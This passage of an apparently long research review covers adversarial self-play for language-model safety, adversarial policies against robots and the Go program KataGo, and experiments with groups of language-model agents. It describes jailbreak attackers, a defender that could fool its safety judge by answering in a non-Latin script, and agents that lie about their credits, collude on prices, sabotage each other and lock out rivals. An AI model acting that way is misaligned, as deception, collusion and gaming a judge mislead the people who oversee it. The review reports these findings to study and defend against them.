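| Self-play | 27.2% | 5.4% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary examples | 50.5% | 12.2% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 37.2% | 8.0% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model safer than fixed attacks did, but both made it less helpful. Adding examples of ordinary conversation restored its helpfulness but reversed some of the safety gain.

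An attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%. Once an attack works against a frozen defender, training gives the attacker little incentive to find another.

### Later designs

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model as both attacker and defender, but it keeps a pool of past failures. A judge scores each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The attacker gets a reward of (score − 1)/4 and the defender gets (5 − score)/4, so a score of 2 gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. If the defender's reward is too low, the prompt goes into the pool. Training most often replays prompts with low defender rewards and few previous replays, and a prompt leaves the pool once the defender handles it well enough.

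On Qwen2.5-7B, this training cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that keeps refining its prompt, from 80.4% to 2.4%, compared with 3.1% for the best competing defence. On another model, Vicuna-7B, some existing defences did better against some attacks. The training used only harmful requests, and the reward formula has no penalty for refusing harmless ones.

Wen and colleagues instead use separate models, arguing that the two roles pull a shared model in opposite directions. Their attacker first learns from examples 20 ways to rewrite a request, because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks. The two models then take turns learning.

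Their comparisons show that a learning attacker doesn't always produce the defender that is hardest to attack. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against the defender from the full method, but only 12.7% against one trained with a frozen attacker. However, the defender trained with a frozen attacker answered just 81% of the harmless requests in another test, compared with 94.5% for the full method. A defender trained on plain harmful prompts, with no attacker, also got down to 12.7%, but it answered only half of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 97% for the full method. The learning attacker therefore mainly helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

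Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, compared their own method, AdvGRPO, with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, which also trains two separate models. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeed | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
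| No extra training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame was the safest overall but refused more harmless requests than AdvGRPO. Figures from different papers are not comparable. For example, Wen and colleagues measured a success rate of 70.1% on WildJailbreak for the same untrained model.

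Training against the larger attacker produced the safer defender, and starting with a weak attacker made the results worse. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones, so a defender that starts level with its attacker soon wins almost every time and has little left to learn from. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's preparatory training, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1% over three runs. The standard deviation between runs rose from 5.4 to 16.9 points, making the outcome much less predictable.

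Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker still ended up repeating a narrow range of attacks, even though its defender kept learning. Training against a defender that keeps learning therefore doesn't guarantee varied attacks, despite the result from Liu and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety is why their defender did poorly on the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which differ from those its attacker wrote. They tried two existing remedies that make word choice more random, but neither solved the problem.

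All of these defenders were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

### When the judge is wrong

A frozen judge still counts as a fixed rule because the reward function stays the same throughout training. But its score only estimates what the designer cares about, so it equals the true score plus an error. Training maximises this sum, so the defender gains as much from an answer the judge overrates as from one that is really safer.

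The judge's random errors mostly average out, but its systematic errors don't. If the judge rates harmful answers as safe whenever they are in an unusual format, the defender earns full reward for them. The attacker won't expose the problem, because it earns nothing for harm that the judge misses. If the judge instead mistakes harmless answers on some subject for harmful ones, the attacker learns to bring up that subject and the defender learns to refuse to discuss it.

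Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against one such error with a fixed rule. If the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the defender's answer are non-Latin, the defender gets zero reward regardless of the judge's verdict. This stops the defender from evading the judge by switching to a language with a non-Latin script, but not by other means.

Liu and colleagues argue that their gains don't come only from fitting the judge used in training. They trained a model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it still improved when WildGuard graded it. Attacks on it also succeeded less often when graded by other judges. Liu and colleagues report that the success rate against the 14B model fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for PAIR, and from 76% to 66% for a method that attacks over several turns of conversation.

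Results from Wen and colleagues suggest that the choice of judge can still matter a lot. They trained with Qwen3Guard, and with the same model as the judge, their method cut the success rate of plain HarmBench prompts from 25.0% to 1.9%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rate fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. The defender may have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's errors. But Self-RedTeam, which normally trains with WildGuard, shows a similar gap (4.7% with Qwen3Guard as the judge and 19.4% with GPT-4o), so at least part of the difference probably comes from the judges or the test set-ups.

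Another option is to keep training the judge. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes an earlier system, Cooper, that trains the policy and the reward model together and uses a rule-based checker to correct the reward model. That works for tasks such as mathematics, where a rule can check the answer, but no such rule exists for checking whether an answer is harmful.

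## Do agents trained this way withstand new opponents?

The warehouse guard in the last section looked safe until an attacker learned to use a decoy. Researchers test for weaknesses like this by freezing the trained agent and training a new opponent solely to beat it. In the board game Go, such opponents have beaten programs far stronger than any human, even though they lose to human amateurs.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

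Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play. In one game, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Once the runner is frozen, the Markov game becomes a problem for a single learner, because the runner's policy π is just another part of the environment:

P′(s′ | s, a) = the sum over b of π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

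Here a is the blocker's action and b is the runner's. The attacker doesn't need access to π, since it can learn by playing against the runner. Gleave and colleagues trained theirs for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the original robots.

The ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched.

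To find out why, the researchers hid the adversary from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed value:

| | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner sees its opponent** | 47% | 86% |
| **Runner can't see its opponent** | 78% | 1% |

Hiding an ordinary blocker from the runner made the runner perform worse, but hiding the adversary made the runner almost unbeatable, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner saw. Training had found the particular poses that disrupted this runner. Unfamiliarity alone wasn't enough, because blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

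The attack's success depended on how much the adversary could change what its victim observed. In a sumo game where falling over meant losing, one adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and in 88% of games its victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games. They did much worse when both players had four-legged bodies, whose position takes 15 numbers to describe instead of 24.

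Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against its adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first one had. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner. The retraining still helped somewhat, since the adversary now had to physically get in the runner's way.

### Attacking a superhuman Go program

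The robots were not especially skilled, so their weakness might have disappeared with better training. Go is a much harder test for an attacker. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures an opponent's connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Go is zero-sum, both players see the whole board, and the code enforces every rule.

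Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Like AlphaZero, it learns by self-play and searches ahead from moves suggested by a neural network, which also estimates its chance of winning. The amount of search before each move is measured in "visits", and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits.

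The adversary could query a copy of KataGo's network but not see its weights. The adversary's network started out random and learned only from its side of each game, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary self-play program assumes that its opponent would choose the same moves it would, which would have been wrong here.

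The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it first played early versions of KataGo saved during its training. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more.

KataGo would pass when it was far ahead, and the first adversary learned to pass in reply, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, territory doesn't count if it still contains enemy stones, even doomed ones, so the adversary won. It beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games, after training with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo.

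Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with an enforced rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the attack on the protected program, and this time the training produced an adversary that captured large rings of stones. This "cyclic" adversary took 14% as much computation as KataGo. It also beat the normal program without the passing rule:

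| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Cyclic adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

### Why the cyclic attack works

The adversary first places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and gradually fills in the empty points next to it. A human player would notice the danger and rescue the ring in time. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before losing the whole ring.

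Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity was similar up to layer 25 and then diverged sharply in a few parts of layer 26. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network uses a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups.

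Self-play is bad at exposing a mistake like this because both players share it. The copy that could attack the ring also rates it as safe, so it is unlikely to attack, and the other copy can leave the ring undefended without losing it. Large rings are also rare in ordinary games. Suppose a dangerous one appears in one game in 10,000 and KataGo then always loses. Its average score falls by at most 0.0001, which is far too little to show up in a rating. But an attacker can create a ring in almost every game.

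Average strength is a poor guide to exploitability, which measures how far an agent's average result against the most damaging opponent falls below the value of the game. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players draw lots for colours, the value of Go is 0.5 by symmetry. An adversary that wins 97.3% of games leaves KataGo with an average of 0.027, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473 out of a possible 0.5. From that win rate, the Elo formula would rate the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, yet the adversary loses to amateurs who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game.

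Two other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still choosing its moves by predicting what KataGo would do.

People transferred the attack much more successfully. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

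### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary about 50% more, against the new versions. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when KataGo used 100,000.

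In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence and two others more thoroughly. They considered Go a favourable case for a defender because the attacker has few legal moves and the program is already far better than humans. A novice can also easily defend against the cyclic attack once someone explains it.

The table shows the attackers' win rates, with KataGo's visits in brackets where they differ between tests:

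| Defence | Original cyclic adversary | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096), 91% (512) |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | not reported separately | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent at most | 42% (65,536), 81% (512) |
| Transformer network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Training on the hand-made positions protected KataGo against the attack they came from. By December 2023, it had trained on them for more than twice as long as the version Wang and colleagues had beaten, but new cyclic attacks still worked. After its developer added positions from those attacks too, another attacker succeeded by making the ring longer and larger.

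The 91% result came from a different kind of attack. Most versions of Go have a "superko" rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then needs to take one back but can't because of the superko rule. This brings a dead group of the adversary's stones back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for the moves that the rule forbids. But the rule hardly ever affects the result of a normal game, so training may have done little to teach the network when it matters. The gift attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

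The second defence was a version of the loop in which attacker and defender take turns learning. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary in 18% of its games and by self-play in the rest. They then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. With at least 16 visits, the final KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But one more round of adversary training produced an adversary that won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

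They also trained a separate attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo. It won 81% of games against the defended program at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% as much computation. It also used a cyclic attack, but it won only 4% of games when the defended program searched more deeply, at 4,096 visits.

The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo at the time used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and spreads it across the board layer by layer. A transformer can relate any two points directly, so it might recognise a ring more easily. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program that won two of three games against professionals. Their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman. With further training, the cyclic adversary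 beat it 78% of the time. This rules out convolution as the sole cause, but a much larger transformer might still do better.

Tseng and colleagues point to two problems. The first is that defences don't generalise well. A human sees nearly the same danger in a ring around a large group and a ring around a small one, but KataGo can learn to handle one and still misjudge the other. The second is that training lacks diversity. In self-play, a program meets only an opponent of the same strength that chooses moves in the same way. Each new adversary also tends to settle on the first variation that works, so nine adversaries trained in sequence covered only a small part of the possible cyclic attacks.

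Finding weaknesses with less computation could help with both problems. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches for varied situations that a policy handles badly, without training an attacker. Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that keep a population of different strategies, such as PSRO, or that aim more directly at an equilibrium, such as DeepNash, but they did not test these in Go.

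### Go programs in 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since those experiments. According to its training site, the program first supported transformers in an official release in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. Its strongest network is now a transformer, and the developers expect further gains from fixing problems in its training.

The site's ratings come from more than two million games between KataGo networks, so they only measure how strong those networks are against each other. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against an attacker trained to beat them, so whether the attack still works on the current KataGo is an open question. The 2024 experiment gives reason to doubt that switching to a transformer is enough to stop the attack, but it used a weaker program with no training on cyclic positions.

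A match against the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, is a recent measure of KataGo's ordinary strength. 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, reported that Shin lost the first game in July 2026 and won the next two. But Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game, Shin chose a long opening sequence that left less of the board to fight over, and kept 4.5 points of his lead.

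The best human player thus needed two extra stones to win by playing good Go, while the expert who used the cyclic attack could give an earlier version of KataGo nine extra stones and still win. The first result measures strength in ordinary play and the second measures vulnerability to a particular attack, and neither can be worked out from the other.

### Could search or detection protect the agent?

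A defender doesn't need to be unbeatable if attacks take too much computation. More search makes KataGo harder to exploit, cutting the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%. But at 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and the adversary still won most games using only 600 visits.

Combining search with adversarial training worked better. After the nine rounds of training, beating KataGo at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much computation as beating it at 256, and the same attacker made almost no progress at 4,096. Wang and colleagues had already found that attackers needed more computation to gain each percentage point of win rate against a version with adversarial training. They think it plausible that with much more of this training, exploiting KataGo could take too much computation to be practical.

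In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to beat them, which favors the defender once an attack is known. But the final adversary had used only 26% as much computation as it took to build the program it attacked. An attacker also needs only one attack that works, whereas the defender has to anticipate all of them.

An operator could also try to detect an attack while it is happening. All these experiments used a frozen victim, which can lose to the same trick repeatedly. A real operator could notice the losses and retrain the program, or watch its internal activity for warning signs. Gleave and colleagues found that their adversaries caused activity very unlike that caused by normal opponents. However, opponents that moved at random caused activity almost as unusual, and most of them were harmless. In the sumo game with two-legged robots, even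 some competent but unfamiliar opponents caused activity as unusual as random ones did. An alarm based on unusual activity would therefore often go off when there was no attack.

Detection also has to come early enough. KataGo's estimate of its chances is a poor warning because it often drops only when the ring can no longer be saved. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning. These work only if the attacker has to practise on the defended program, because an attacker who has prepared on a private copy may need to win only once.

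### Is Go a special case?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so training can cover only a tiny part of the game, and their attacker could query an exact copy of its victim without limit. In heads-up limit poker, by contrast, researchers have calculated that one policy's exploitability is almost zero. High exploitability is therefore not inevitable in a zero-sum game, but the poker result depended on the game being small enough to check in full.

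Image recognition has followed a similar course to Go. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes how researchers repeatedly built defences against particular attacks, and others then found new attacks that got past them. For example, when researchers trained image classifiers against one-step attacks, others responded with multi-step attacks.

Language models trained against an attacker also remain partly vulnerable. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested AdvGame, one of the methods from the last section, with attacks that adapt to the model they target. AdvGame resisted these much better than the models it was compared with. Two attacks that write readable prompts, the kind its training was mainly meant to stop, succeeded 9.1% and 12.8% of the time. A third, GCG, succeeded 24.4% of the time.

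## Do language-model agents behave predictably under the same rules?

Go programs and simulated robots learn their policies in the game they play, so its rewards shape what they do. A language-model agent usually has a policy before the simulation starts, because its developer has already trained the model on text and many other tasks. The simulation only adds a prompt with a role, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The rules are therefore much less useful for predicting what the agent will try to do. Several experiments in 2026 kept the rules the same and changed the model, the role or the other agents to see which of these a forecaster needs to know.

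### Five towns with the same rules

Emergence World is the simulated town where the ban on arson was only text. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Every copy had the same map, tools, starting resources and ten roles, such as scientist, resource strategist and conflict mediator. Only the language model differed. Four towns each used a different model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four.

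Each agent constantly lost energy and died when it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Agents started with three credits and could earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved grants. Agents could also propose laws, which needed 70% approval.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
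| Gemini | 10 | 683 | a moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | none | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | many, about 55% in favour | 15 |

The crime figures come from a blog post in which Akkil and colleagues summarised the study. The post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent in their paper gives 237. The post and the paper also differ on whether the Claude town or the mixed town voted more.

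The Grok agents were all dead after about four days and the GPT-5-mini agents within seven. Violence doesn't explain this, since the most violent town kept all its inhabitants and one of the most peaceful lost them all. The GPT-5-mini agents failed to do what they needed to survive. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) examined the published logs and found that agents appeared to die from lack of energy, not crime. Some still had credits they could have used to recharge.

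Which town behaved best also depends on what is counted. The Claude agents committed no crimes, but Akkil and colleagues verified more lies in their town than in any other. In 18 cases, a Claude agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the town's ledger showed it had some. The mixed town had 7 such cases, the Grok town 4 and the Gemini town 3. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference, because an agent that told the same lie to five neighbours added five cases.

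### Which rules were really fixed?

Like the ban on arson, the bans on violence and theft were only stated rules, and every agent had working tools for punching and stealing. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the complaints had no effect.

The agents also received mixed instructions. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, but also stated that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool came with an instruction to use it only if the agent's character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The crime figures therefore partly measure how each model resolved the mixed instructions.

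The agents could change some of the rules too. An approved proposal could amend the constitution, add a shared tool, or create or remove an agent. This is still a Markov game with fixed rules if the current laws and tools are treated as part of the state. But a language model reviewed the proposals and carried out the approved ones, so the transition rule P depended partly on that model's judgement, which nobody can write down as a table. In practice, the agents passed many laws but added only two tools across all five towns, and used them nine times in total.

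The simulation also included live news, New York weather and internet access. The news and weather followed the same schedule in every town, so they are unlikely to explain why the towns differed. But anyone who repeated the experiment a month later would give the agents different news, so the platform lets researchers switch these feeds off.

### One run or several?

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration several times, and that the numbers varied but each town's overall outcome was consistent. They show one representative run per town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, however, state that there was only one run per model, five in total. The published logs cover only the representative runs, so other researchers can't check how similar the rest were.

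The disagreement matters because a few runs give only a rough estimate of a probability. Even if a town collapses in three runs out of three, the true probability of collapse could be as low as 37%, since three collapses in a row would then happen about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). When Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their own version of the town, runs with identical rules differed widely.

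Ten agents in a town don't provide ten independent observations. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested this with groups of eight copies of one model, Qwen3-122B. The copies spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a public budget. Before and after, they answered a ten-question personality test unrelated to the budget. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points more per personality trait than those of copies that received the same briefing but had no discussion. This difference was almost the same for two different budgets.

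Much of this shift may have happened even if the agents had not talked to each other. Copies that spent the same number of turns writing alone shifted about three-quarters as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents change one another's unrelated answers. But agents that talk to each other share a history, so researchers should still treat a town as a single observation, as Zheng and colleagues recommend.

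### Claude agents among other models

The mixed town had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. Akkil and colleagues report in their blog post that Claude agents were peaceful when they were only with each other, but began to use intimidation and theft in this town. They conclude that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The log in their paper shows a smaller change. One of the two Claude agents, Kade, committed three violations, and the other committed none. On day 10, after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These violations made up 0.04% of the two Claude agents' 8,168 actions.

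Kade need not have learned anything from its peers to do this. If its policy was always to retaliate against anyone who burned its home, the same policy would have produced no crimes in the Claude town, where nobody burned homes. In the notation of Markov games, π(a | s) could be identical in both towns, with only the states s differing. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At its mixed-town rate of three violations in 4,122 actions, it would commit 1.3 violations there on average, and none about a quarter of the time.

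The Grok agents changed far more. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the other agents restraining them. However, Grok ran only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and the conflict mediator, whose prompt told it to "manufacture productive conflict", ran on Gemini. Some of the drop could therefore come from the difference in roles. A cleaner test would keep the same model in a given role and change only the models in the other roles.

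Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's count. As a group, the Gemini agents committed violations in 4.2% of their actions, not much below the 5.3% in their own town.

### Copies that make the same choices

An observer can learn a good deal about how copies of an agent will behave by watching one of them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents that used the same Claude model. In one, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. In a writing workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

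Agents can make the same choice without copying each other. If a model picks a certain name 60% of the time, about 18 of 30 copies will pick it even when each chooses independently.

Shared habits make each agent easier to predict, but they also make extreme results for the group more likely. If each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a certain mistake, three will make it on average. The chance that all 30 make it is 10⁻³⁰ if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they always choose alike.

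Anthropic found failures of this kind. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. In another test, agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million and accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and often different underlying models.

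### Prices and conflicting goals

Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents sell goods bought at the same wholesale price, with each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without any direct communication, they used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

For a single round, the standard theory predicts that sellers charge no more than their costs, because a rival can take all the customers of anyone who charges more. Repeating the game adds other equilibria. Suppose that n sellers share a total profit of M per round, and that if one of them undercuts the rest, everyone charges cost price from then on. A seller who keeps to the high price expects

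M/n × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = M / (n(1 − γ))

where γ is the discount on later rounds. A seller who undercuts gets about M once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as good if γ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. High and low prices can both be equilibria, so the rules didn't determine which the agents would reach. Whether pricing algorithms collude in real markets is a separate question.

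The choice of model made a large difference when agents had incompatible goals. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same software and told each to translate it into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

How these conflicts ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended with one agent shutting the others out or were unresolved when time ran out. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents ran a contest to see which version of the software performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments.

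With 120 episodes, a rate of 98% has a standard error of only about 1.3 percentage points. The episodes provide much stronger evidence about a model than a single town does, because they show how often each ending occurs. But this evidence applies to copies of one model in one kind of conflict. More capable models didn't always use less force. In some episodes, the two Mythos models locked out the other agents before making peace.

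Testing a model alone can give a poor forecast of how a group will behave. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups using the other models did so in only 17% to 36%.

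### Sudden collapse in a deterministic puzzle

Even a single agent in a world without chance can be hard to forecast. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested language-model agents on puzzles in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. In the main puzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order. Song and Cai varied the number of rooms, containers and items the agent had to track, which they call the state size, and the number of conditions each action depended on. They ran 100 games at each of 16 settings.

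Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, solved every puzzle of size 5 and none of size 20 or more. In a finer set of tests under the simplest conditions, the drop came at a size of about 14. Tests on small puzzles alone would have given no reason to expect complete failure on moderately larger ones.

To find out what went wrong, Song and Cai had the agent write down its view of the puzzle after every step and compared these notes with the true state. Across three kinds of puzzle and two models, the notes became seriously wrong before the agent's first illegal move in 71% to 78% of the failures they analysed near the drop. In nearly all the rest, both happened at the same step. The notes typically became seriously wrong two steps before the illegal move.

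Song and Cai compare this to water suddenly boiling, and argue that errors don't just build up gradually. But a gradual loss of reliability can also produce a steep drop in success when a task has many steps. An agent that must get 40 steps right finishes 67% of the time if it has a 99% chance of success at each step, 13% of the time at 95%, and 1.5% at 90%. The researchers also chose this puzzle for their main tests partly because success fell steeply in a pilot, so it may not be typical.

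It was hard to guess from a model's general ability where the drop would occur. GPT-4o began failing at a size of about 16 and the smaller GPT-4o mini at about 19, although Song and Cai write that stronger models reach the drop later. Llama-3 70B began failing at about 10. All four models are weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which may fail at larger sizes or not show the same pattern, so a forecaster would have to test them.

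### What predicts behaviour best?

In Emergence World, a town had no crimes when its agents ran on one model and hundreds when they ran on another. Other evidence from groups also suggests that the model affects behaviour more than the role prompt does. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, telling them which teams to form or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference to the result. However, different generations of Claude divided and combined their work in very different ways.

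A larger experiment separated model and role more carefully. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran 214 simulated social networks with five small open models. They gave each agent a persona taken from a real AI agent's social-media account, and rotated which model played which persona. They then measured how many comments each agent's posts received:

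| Models in the network | Variation explained by the model | Variation explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received the most comments in 94% of the two- and three-model networks that included it. In the four-model networks, knowing an agent's persona did not help predict results for agents left out of the fit, and knowing its language model still left about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

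*Stable Personas* (2026) reports that the assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in how strongly an agent expressed that persona in conversation, while the model explained less than 3%. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result above, because the two studies measured different things. A prompt can reliably make an agent sound like a certain character without determining how other agents respond to it.

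These percentages also depend on how much the researchers varied each factor. Suppose switching between two models adds 4 crimes and switching between two roles adds 2. If all four combinations are equally common and the effects add up, the variances are 4 for the model and 1 for the role, so the model explains 80% of the variation. If the researchers choose more extreme roles that differ by 8 crimes, the role's variance rises to 16 and the model's share falls to 20%, although the models haven't changed. In two studies by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, every agent in their version of the town used the same Grok model, and the conflict mediator committed 86% to 90% of the crimes.

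The story in which a task is set may affect agents' behaviour more than their persona does. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) gave agents the same underlying decisions in different stories. Agents talked to people more in medical stories, read more documents in computing stories and ran more tests in crime stories. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the persona did. A forecaster who knows only the formal rules would treat these tasks as the same game and fail to predict these differences.

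Incentives predicted behaviour well in the pricing game, where the agents had an explicit goal and pursued it. They predicted behaviour much less well in Emergence World. The agents there needed energy to live, but the GPT-5-mini agents let their energy run out and died. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also found that the agents' crimes gained them nothing of value. An incentive in the code helps a forecaster only if the agents act on it.

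Of the four factors, the model is the best single predictor of an agent's behavior when the agents run on different models, but the role can matter more when they all run on the same one. Companions affect which situations an agent faces, as Flora's fires did for Kade, so their influence is hard to express as a fixed percentage. None of these experiments varied all four factors together.

### Do the first days forecast the end?

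Akkil and colleagues argue that the towns had diverged within the first week, and that predicting how they end up from early data is realistic. Their day-by-day log allows a rough check of this claim. A language model flagged every action that seemed to break a rule, including lies. It overcounts, so the totals are higher than the crime figures above, but it treated all the towns alike.

| Town | Flagged after 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days | At the end | Agents alive at the end |
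|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 51 | 244 | 414 | 414 | 0 |
| Gemini | 14 | 90 | 249 | 1,018 | 10 |
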